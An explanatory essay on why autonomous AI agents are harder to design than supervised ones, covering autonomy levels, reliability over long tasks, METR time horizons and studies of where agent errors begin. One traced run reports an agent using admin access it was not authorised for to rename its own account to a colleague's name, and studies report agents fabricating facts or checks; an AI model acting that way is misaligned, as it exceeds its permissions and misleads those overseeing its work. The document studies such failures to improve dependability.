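# Why AI systems that act with little human supervision are harder to design

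## What a human supervisor does for an AI system

An AI agent is an AI model, today usually a large language model, with tools for taking actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments. In assisted operation, a person reviews or approves the agent's steps before they take effect. In autonomous operation, the agent works through a task with little or no human involvement, and a person may see the result only hours later. The same model can serve in both, but whether an assisted system can be made autonomous just by removing the person depends on what that person was doing.

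The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares how two leading AI companies use it. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. OpenAI's definition requires independence, so a system that waits for approval at every step would hardly count. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also defines agents by their use of tools, which leaves independence as a separate question. This definition is more useful for comparing one agent with and without a supervisor.

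A language model on its own only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, turns that text into action. The harness gives the model the task and a list of available tools, and the model outputs the name of a tool to use. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the next input, and repeats this until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the process reaches a limit. It also keeps the records and schedules any checks. A step is one action and the result the agent observes. A run is one attempt at a task from start to end, and its trajectory is the full record of its actions and observations. A trajectory can be misleading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends with a message that the flight is booked, when success depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

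Many older machines also act without anyone watching. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) proposes that an autonomous agent senses its environment and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets this definition because the heating it switches on changes the temperature it measures next. A payroll program doesn't, because its output does not normally affect its later input, and it runs once and then waits for the next call. Franklin and Graesser accepted counting the thermostat as an agent in order to have a definition at all.

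A thermostat runs alone all winter but can do almost nothing, so autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without a person's involvement, differs from capability, meaning what the system is able to do. For someone who has to build or approve a system, who chose its next action, and when, matters more than how long it runs alone. The thermostat's designer chose its actions years ago. The author of a payroll script wrote out every branch, and a tester can go through them. In an agent, the model's output determines the next step during the run, from a range of actions that nobody has listed in full.

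### The invoice agent, with a clerk and without

A company might use an agent to pay its suppliers in batches of 100 invoices. For each invoice, the agent would take five steps: read it, match it to a purchase order, check the amount, pay it, and record the payment. If each invoice is one run, a batch has 100 runs and 500 steps.

In the assisted version, a clerk approves every step before the agent takes it. Most approvals are routine, but one afternoon the agent reads a German supplier's "1840,00" (€1,840) as 184,000. The clerk knows that this supplier never bills more than a couple of thousand euros and corrects the figure. Another invoice has no order number, but the clerk remembers that the warehouse ordered those pallets by phone. A correct bill for €30,000 still needs approval from someone authorised to spend that much, and the clerk gives it. A payment made an hour earlier turns out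 to be a duplicate, so the clerk phones the supplier and arranges a refund. Later, three suppliers in a row appear to have changed their bank details, and the clerk halts the batch until somebody has phoned them.

The company then moves the batch to two in the morning, when no clerk is working. The model, the tools and the invoices stay the same. The agent again reads 184,000. This supplier's standing order has no fixed total, so the amount check has nothing to compare the figure with, and the payment goes through. The agent matches the pallets to whichever open order looks closest. It pays the €30,000 bill because its tools don't distinguish large payments from small ones. Nobody notices the duplicate. The three suppliers' payments go to the new accounts, along with payments for anything else they billed that day.

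The clerk's formal task was to approve steps, but in practice the clerk caught errors, supplied facts missing from the agent's input, gave the agent authority to act, repaired damage and decided when to stop.

Records of real use partly support this list. Anthropic took 500,000 occasions on which people interrupted Claude Code, its programming agent, and 500,000 completed turns, and had its model Claude sort the reasons. People most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by interruptions because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). When the agent stopped on its own, its reasons included offering a choice between approaches (35%), clarifying a vague request (13%), requesting missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval (11%). Facts, corrections, authority and stopping all appear in these records, but repair does not,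 presumably because people repair things after the run, when they no longer need to interrupt the agent. The data come from one product used mostly for software, and a model did the sorting, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for invoices.

A text from HFES, the professional society for human factors research (the study of how people work with machines), divides the work of supervising automation differently, into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. Learning is a fair addition, because the clerk knew what the German supplier usually bills only from having seen earlier bills. Authorising is missing, perhaps because the operator of a plant already has authority over it.

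### Removing the person leaves the jobs

The overnight batch needs a replacement for each thing the clerk did. These might include a check that flags implausible amounts, a database that includes phone orders, a spending limit, a procedure for recovering wrong payments, and a rule for halting the batch. The company may also decide to do without one of these and accept the losses. Either way, someone has to decide before the run starts, without knowing which invoices will arrive. This is the main reason autonomous systems are harder to design than assisted ones.

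Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), writing from inside ExxonMobil, reach much the same view in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They argue that when people set goals and constraints but no longer supervise individual steps, concern for correctness moves from supervision during the run to design beforehand, and failures come more often from mistakes in design or specification than from mistakes in execution. This is an informed argument made as part of a governance framework, not a finding based on a count of failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve each action once chains of actions become long and complex. It therefore calls for human decisions at defined points, matched to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and defining those points is also design work.

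A better model partly removes the need for some of the supervisor's jobs. It misreads fewer invoices, and it may well flag three changed bank accounts in a row. But better reading cannot recover an order that exists only in a phone call and a clerk's memory. The company also still has to consent to paying the €30,000 bill, even if the model correctly judges that the bill is genuine.

A clerk who approves five hundred actions in an afternoon can easily become careless. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of approval. It also says that when information is too complex for the user to follow, the user's involvement may introduce errors that the agent alone would have avoided. These problems weaken the case for keeping the clerk, but designers still need to plan how the clerk's jobs will be done, if anything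 to a higher standard than the clerk met.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues sort agents into levels by the role the user still has. The last column of the table applies these levels to the invoice agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user does during a run | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent acts only on request or after approval | The clerk works through the pile and approves every step |
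| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The clerk takes the foreign invoices, the agent the rest |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over | The agent runs the batch and consults the clerk about unusual suppliers |
| L4 | Approver | Responds only when the agent cannot proceed, needs credentials or reaches a consequential action | The agent pays alone but holds large payments for consent |
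| L5 | Observer | Reads the logs and has an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything; the clerk reads the log in the morning |

The assisted version above is close to L1, and the overnight version is L5. Holding some payments until morning would move the overnight version to L4.

Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Their example uses the same model, computer and tools (web browsing, code execution, document writing and control of the computer's screen) at every level. The user's request is also the same, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At L1 the user plans the research, while the agent suggests search queries and summarises reports on demand. At L3 the agent drafts the plan, regenerates it after the user comments, and might ask what the user wants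 from the report. At L4 the agent picks a report format and asks the user only for a yes or no. At L5 it turns the request into a finished report by itself, though it is no more capable than at L1. A weak agent can also run alone if its task is simple and well scoped.

They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. In practice, agency depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unsupervised all day. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the five levels, concludes that the autonomy design determines whether a person must approve an action, but not whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. For example, a bank transfer is equally hard to recall whether or not a clerk approved it.

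It is less clear how far capability and autonomy can be separated. Zheng and colleagues rate them on two scales and treat capability as an upper bound on permitted autonomy. Reviewers first assess what the system can do, then choose a permitted level according to risk, reversibility and accountability. On their scale, the least capable systems may act only when a person invokes them. A thermostat does not fit that rule, because it is simple but acts without being invoked, and elsewhere they allow that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope. The separation seems safest when it is used to restrict a system, since a company can always give a capable agent less autonomy. A company can also let an agent that misreads one invoice in ten run overnight, but the agent would still be unfit to work that way.

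Scales of this kind are much older than language models. According to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea machines, and Parasuraman and colleagues later refined it. The SAE levels for driving automation also depend on who steps in, with the human driver as the fallback at level 3 and the system at level 4.

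### Finding out how autonomous a system is

In commercial products, a person's role often differs between building the agent and running it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used products. On business platforms, a person typically builds the agent at L1 or L2, choosing its triggers, actions and limits. Once deployed, the agent often runs at L3 to L5, and an event such as a new email can start it with no human involvement during the task. Twenty of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, while four that run autonomously have none documented. On some business platforms, a person can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the products, so some may have undocumented stop controls.

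A buyer with access to the source code can use it to assess a system's autonomy. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent without running it, which is inexpensive and avoids the risk of letting it act. The paper rates five attributes from lower to higher autonomy. Two concern impact (the actions the system can take and the environment it can reach), and three concern oversight (how the developer orchestrates the agents, how the system keeps a human in the loop, and what a person can observe). Many of the ratings come directly from settings. In AutoGen, the open-source framework studied in the paper, one parameter determines whether an agent seeks human input always, only at termination, or never.

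Three researchers scored ten AutoGen applications this way. They placed eight in the most autonomous band for actions and seven in the most autonomous band for human involvement. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was substantial overall at 0.64. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools outside the framework. The low agreement on actions matters because a buyer would first want to know what the agent can do.

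It is also hard to tell from code what a setting means in use. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, and conclude that it may depend on the kind of action. Feng and colleagues object that code does not capture how the user and the agent actually interact. They propose running the agent on test tasks, first with no help and then with more in each round, until it passes a set threshold. The amount of help it needed would determine its level. But this makes the level depend on capability again. An agent built to run alone that fails half its tasks would miss the threshold for L5, even though nobody supervises it.

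### Fault, error and failure

Dependable computing, the engineering field concerned with systems that people can justifiably trust, distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. If an agent misreads a number and sends money based on it, the misread number is an error and the payment is a failure, although people tend to call both errors.

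Suppose the harness instructs the model to read commas as thousands separators. This fault may stay dormant for months while every supplier writes amounts in the English style. When the German invoice arrives, the fault becomes active and produces an error, the figure 184,000 in the agent's working record. The failure occurs when the company pays €184,000 for a bill of €1,840. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never lead to a failure. In the clerk's case, the same fault produced the same error, but the supplier still received the right amount.

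Some faults come from outside the system. If the notice of changed bank details is forged, it is an external fault, and it can do harm only because the agent accepts new account numbers without confirmation. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of internal fault a vulnerability. Their definition of failure also covers a system that does exactly what its specification says, if the specification describes the intended function badly. For example, an agent instructed to pay every invoice that matches an order can follow that instruction and still pay the same invoice twice.

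## Estimating how reliability falls as a task gets longer

A tester who watches the invoice agent take a few dozen steps may see no errors. But the overnight batch has 500 steps, and even a small chance of error at each one makes at least one error quite likely. A short calculation gives a first estimate of that likelihood.

### When every step has the same chance of success

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened in earlier steps. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n steps right is p^n. An agent with 99% accuracy per step therefore has a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without an error, while one with 99.9% accuracy has a 90% chance.

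Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round and ask how long a task can be before the success rate drops to some chosen level s. They call the answer the horizon length, H. Setting p^H equal to s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), and so

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

rounded up to a whole step. The table applies both formulas to three levels of accuracy.

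| Accuracy per step | No error in 100 steps | No error in 500 steps | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% | 6,932 steps |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that tests made of short tasks can hide progress. An agent whose horizon doubles from 64 steps to 128 has improved its accuracy per step only from 98.9% to 99.5%, which would look almost flat on a chart of single-step accuracy.

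By the same arithmetic, high reliability over a long task requires a very low error rate per step. At 99.9% reliability per step, the invoice agent gets through 61% of nights without an error. To raise that to 99% of nights, it could make only about one error in 50,000 steps, rather than one in 1,000.

Strictly, p^n is the chance of a run without errors, which is somewhat lower than the chance of a run without failures. The formula also depends on two assumptions, which Sinha and colleagues state but which don't hold up well: that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

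### Accuracy during a long run

To test whether accuracy stays constant, Sinha and colleagues designed a task so simple that a model could fail only by carrying out a step incorrectly. They gave each model a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, because the dictionary was always in the model's input and each word determined the next step.

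They ran this on Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of openly available models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even for the best, the largest Qwen3, the chance of an unbroken run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99%, that would not have happened until turn 69. For the chance to fall to 50% at turn 15, a constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5%, well below that model's accuracy on the first turn.

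Sinha and colleagues also measured accuracy on each turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake couldn't by itself lower later scores. Accuracy still fell as the run went on. One reason is self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its input contains its own earlier mistakes.

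Models that reason before they answer completed far more steps. When Sinha and colleagues put many additions into a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without reasoning, while R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models date from 2025, and newer ones presumably go further. The models also had to add without a calculator, which an agent could be given. The experiment shows that accuracy on the first step can be a poor guide to accuracy on the hundredth, so a builder should measure late steps as well as early ones. The invoice company can avoid part of the problem by starting a new run for each invoice, which keeps each run to five steps.

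### Adding repair to the formula

A running total gives a model nothing to check itself against, but an invoice agent can compare an amount with an order or read a document twice. Suppose that checks detect a share d of errors, and that the agent or some other part of the system repairs a share r of the errors detected. The share of errors that disappear is d × r, and the error rate per step becomes

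(1 − p)(1 − dr)

With 99.9% accuracy per step, d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, repair lowers the rate of uncorrected errors from 0.1% to 0.028% per step. The chance of a night with no uncorrected errors rises from 61% to 87%, and the 50% horizon rises from 693 steps to about 2,475. Without repair, a model would have to cut its error rate by a factor of almost four to match this.

Out of every 1,000 errors in this example, the checks miss 200, and the system finds another 80 but fails to repair them, so most of the errors that remain are undetected. Repairing every detected error would make 90% of nights flawless, while detecting every error and repairing them at the same rate as before would make 95% flawless. If the checks caught only half the errors, the figure would be 76%.

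The formula leaves out false alarms. A check can flag a correct step, and the attempted repair may then introduce an error. If this happens once in 10,000 steps, the share of nights without errors drops from 87% to 83%, and a check that raises false alarms more often could easily cancel its own benefit. The value of d is also hard to know in advance. If the agent rereads the German invoice with the same faulty instruction about commas, it gets the same wrong figure again. A check that catches 80% of the errors in a test may therefore catch hardly any errors from one particular fault. The formula also assumes that errors are repaired before payment, because afterwards the company has to recover money it has already sent.

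### A few bad invoices, or all of them

Requiring a night with no errors is a harsh standard for a batch of 100 separate invoices. At 99.9% per step, each five-step invoice has a 99.5% chance of being processed correctly, so the company would average one bad invoice every two nights. If errors on different invoices are independent, three or more bad invoices would occur on less than 2% of nights. The accounts department can probably tolerate that, depending on the amounts.

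Now suppose all the invoices are in a foreign currency, and the agent looks up the exchange rate once, at the start of the batch. If it has a 0.5% chance of getting the rate wrong and makes no other errors, the average is again one bad invoice every two nights. The company has a flawless night 99.5% of the time, but about once in 200 nights, all 100 payments are wrong. The average is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to run the batch unattended. The company also has to identify which steps the invoices share, and check a step like the currency lookup much more than its small part in the work would suggest.

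METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, similarly distinguishes a long task from many short ones. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the work is easy to split among many workers. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. By this standard, the nightly batch is a short task done 100 times, unless something like the exchange rate links the invoices.

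Similar tasks tend to fail together, even when none depends on another. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined METR's data, in which each AI model attempts the same task several times. If the attempts were independent and METR's fitted success rates were right, a model's attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%. A model can usually do a given task or it usually can't, so a second try often adds little. An agent that misreads one bill from the German supplier will probably misread all of them.

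### What a time horizon measures

METR's best-known measurement, the 50% time horizon, resembles the horizon length of Sinha and colleagues, but it is based on human time instead of steps. METR had professional software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks, typically about four people per task, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks there were no usable times, so METR used an expert's estimate. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program scores every run as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve that shows how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

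A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR says explicitly that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can work alone. When the model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than the person.

The "half" is also an average over quite different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could therefore find GPT-5 very reliable or useless, depending on which of these tasks its work resembles.

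METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The people whose work set the task times were new to each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project might need much less time. The tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones. METR deliberately left out context like a clerk's memory of a phone order, to make the tasks fair to both people and AI agents.

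### Three accounts of how failure builds up

A success rate of 50% is far too low for paying suppliers. Applying METR's data to that work requires estimating how much shorter a task must be for the agent to succeed 99% of the time, and the estimate depends on how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest model, in which the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If it never changes, the chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, as it does in p^n, but with moments in place of steps. The 50% horizon is then the half-life, so an agent with a 10-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of 10-hour tasks, 25% of 20-hour tasks and 12.5% of 30-hour tasks.

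The Weibull distribution, which medical statisticians and engineers use for lifetimes, lets the hazard change. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

0.5^((t/T)^k)

where k is the shape. A shape of 1 gives Ord's constant hazard, and a shape below 1 means that the hazard falls as time passes. Weibull curves fitted to METR's data in January 2026 had a shape of about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. At 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles, and at 0.37 by more than a third. On this account, a person who survives the first few minutes of a task seldom fails later, while a model keeps more of its early risk.

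METR itself uses a logistic curve. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR gives the formula, which is equivalent to

1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where β is a slope that METR estimates separately for each model. Test designers use curves like this to describe how a pupil's chance of a right answer falls as questions get harder. The curve treats a longer task as a harder one and has nothing to say about when in a run the agent fails.

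The table shows what these curves predict for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. A slope of 0.6 is close to what METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026 with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over an hour.

| Curve | Task length for 80% success | Task length for 99% success | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 hours 13 minutes | 9 minutes | 6% |
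| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 31 seconds | 20% |
| Logistic, slope 1 | 2 hours 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 20% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 1 hour | 17 seconds | 30% |

All four curves give the same success rate at 10 hours, but the task length at which they predict 99% success varies about thirtyfold. Suppose the agent's horizon for invoices is also 10 hours and an invoice takes a clerk three minutes. Constant hazard then predicts about one wrong invoice every three nights, while the Weibull curve predicts almost three a night and the logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 predicts four a night. The company might accept the first error rate but would surely reject the other two, even though the horizon is the same in all three cases.

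Constant hazard is the most optimistic of these curves for short tasks and the most pessimistic for long ones. The choice between the Weibull and logistic curves matters much less than the value of their shape or slope parameter. For very short tasks, both predict a failure rate roughly proportional to the task's length raised to the power of that parameter. If the parameter is 0.6 for both, the curves stay within a factor of two of each other even at 99% success. For short tasks, the estimate of the parameter depends on a small number of surprising failures.

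METR's data do not show which account is right. The note compares several curves by leaving out one group of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the remaining groups and checking its predictions for the group left out. The Weibull curve did about as well as the logistic one. In a separate comparison across 14 models, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven and the logistic for the other seven. The curves differ most at very high success rates, where estimating the failure rate takes very many runs on easy tasks.

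### Why a falling hazard can be misleading

METR records only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong, so the Weibull fits estimate the hazard by comparing success rates on short and long tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks is enough to make that hazard fall, so this decline doesn't necessarily contradict Sinha and colleagues, who saw models get worse during a run.

If half of an agent's tasks carry a constant 1% chance of failure per step and the other half a constant 10%, the average hazard starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed and most runs on the easy ones are still going, so the average hazard among the surviving runs falls to 2.2%, even though the agent has not improved. METR's tasks are mixed, as the GPT-5 results show, so the fitted shape of 0.6 to 0.9 may reflect the variety of tasks more than agents growing steadier as they work.

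If the hazard really fell during each run, a company could supervise the beginning closely and the rest less so. If the apparent fall comes from mixing tasks, a long run on a hard task is as dangerous in its last hour as in its first, or more so if self-conditioning sets in. To tell these cases apart, a builder needs records of when errors occurred within runs of the same kind, which a table of passes and failures doesn't contain.

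### METR's recent measurements

METR's original task set has too few long tasks to measure leading models precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews forecasts made in January. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, half of what Cotra had predicted for the end of the year. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model succeeded at most of the tasks and few were long enough to test its limits.

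In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. A month later, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and concluded that the models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but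 models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement.

Newsroom America gives the doubling time of the earlier chart as four months, which fits the recent pace better than the whole record. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) reports that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Doubling every four months multiplies a horizon by eight in a year. If errors occurred independently at each step, this would mean cutting the error rate per step to an eighth.

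### How far the numbers depend on the method

The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, an untested possibility that could affect the doubling time too.

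METR reported similar problems in its March note. It had just corrected a mistake in its fitting method, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The choice of tasks probably matters most, since there are only about 230, none longer than 30 hours, and a different selection could often halve or double a result. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the change came from a handful of machine-learning problems that the model was unusually good at. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks.

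For one test in the note, METR changed every failure by Opus 4.6 on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The resulting hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, yet its 50% horizon is 9 hours instead of 12. This happens because a logistic curve fits poorly when a capable model sometimes fails at trivial tasks. Those failures make the curve's slope shallower, which also raises its predictions for long tasks. Without them the curve is steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours. The change in the 80% horizon matters more to a company that needs dependable work on short tasks, but someone who read only the 50% figure would think the model had got worse.

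Human task times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely to have had their length overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. In the other direction, METR averages only the successful human attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people who failed raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It isn't obvious which correction should outweigh the other, and a cautious reader would treat a 12-hour horizon as somewhere between several hours and a few days.

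Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, with how to interpret an increase in the horizon. They used results from 26 AI models to estimate how hard each task is for AI, then compared this with how long the task takes a person. Difficulty rises with human time over most of the range but is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a model that can do a 2-minute task is close to being able to do a 30-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

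They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did, mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same results, so the criticism affects estimates for the GPT-4 period more than the latest figures. It also matters for the longer tasks that METR is now adding, because difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, and a chart of horizons alone would not show this.

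The widest disagreement is about whether any of this carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for matching models. For the best models of September 2026, Naam extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, which Naam derived from a general index of benchmark scores. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam acknowledges and answers. These problems could explain some of the gap, but they would have to be enormous to explain all of it. METR also expects agents to do worse on real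 work than on its tidy tasks.

The time a task takes a person may not be the right scale for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies in which it predicted AI success poorly, one on understanding videos and another on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The same could well be true of invoices. A clerk can read a bill that uses a decimal comma as quickly as any other, but the agent in the example reads the amount as a hundred times larger than it is.

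## Finding where errors enter a long run and why they persist

A success rate shows how often an agent fails, but a builder who wants to fix the agent needs to know which step went wrong. That step often comes before the end of a failed run. The invoice company would discover the €184,000 payment on its bank statement, but the agent made the error three steps before the payment, when it misread a comma. In a run of a hundred steps, the error can be much further back.

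### Tracing one failed run

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent's run in a simulated software company built to test agents. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner, through the company chat, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. It had an administrator's login for the chat, and it opened the user administration page and changed the name of its own account to "Alex Turner". Then it sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no repository copied and the account still under its new name.

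The visible symptom is the 81 turns the agent spent waiting. It waited because it assumed that Alex had received the question, which it had sent to the wrong person. The error began when the agent chose to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory, though the task gave it no authority to edit accounts. Two later observations contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent responded to neither, and nothing in the harness flagged the run.

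Someone who saw only the last 81 turns might add a limit on waiting. That would have ended the run sooner, but the account would still have had the wrong name, and Alex would still not have received the question.

### Where errors start

Wang and colleagues traced 95 other failed runs in the same way, from six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. Most of the runs (88) belong to Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at questions that require web searches and other tools. For each run, the researchers recorded the origin, meaning the earliest mistake that led to the final failure.

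The median error originated 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between origin and symptom was 67% of the run's length. That was often only a few steps, because many runs were short, but the longest was 126 steps. Of the origins, 42% were wrong decisions that an agent made despite having adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent asserted a fact it had not found or a check it had not made, or gave a tool placeholder text instead of a real value. Misread or dropped observations, like the decimal comma, made up 11%. Most of the rest were faulty handoffs between agents, tool problems and defective instructions.

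Fabrications led to a visible failure after a median of 5 steps, and misread observations did so after 8.5. Agents usually reported a fabricated fact within a few turns but tended to build on a misread one for longer.

A language model, Claude, did all the annotation, and nobody has yet checked a sample of its annotations by hand. The runs come from collections published in 2025, so the agents date from that year or earlier. The agents worked in sandboxes and changed no shared or outside system, so the runs include nothing comparable to a payment that the company cannot recall.

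Who&When provides a partial check, because people had already marked the "decisive" step in each run, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the origin at the same step in 40 of the 88 runs. In 37 it chose an earlier step, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on. In 11 it chose a later step, mostly because the agents had repaired the marked error and then failed for another reason. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) lists other definitions, such as the earliest critical failure from which an agent does not recover, so results from different studies are only roughly comparable.

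Even so, other studies also found that errors start early. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs by coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands. Of these runs, 1,184 failed. A model drafted the annotations, and two people independently read each failed run and settled the labels. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), people marked the first mistake in runs of 20 to 200 steps. The median positions of that mistake in the paper's three groups of tasks were steps 14, 7 and 2.5.

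Zhao and colleagues also found that in 58% of decisive errors, the agent already had the information to avoid the mistake. Acting on an unverified assumption accounted for 31% of decisive errors, and ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement accounted for another 15%. A lack of knowledge or skill explained 33%. The seven models date from 2025, and newer ones presumably lack knowledge less often, but it is less clear that they check their assumptions more often.

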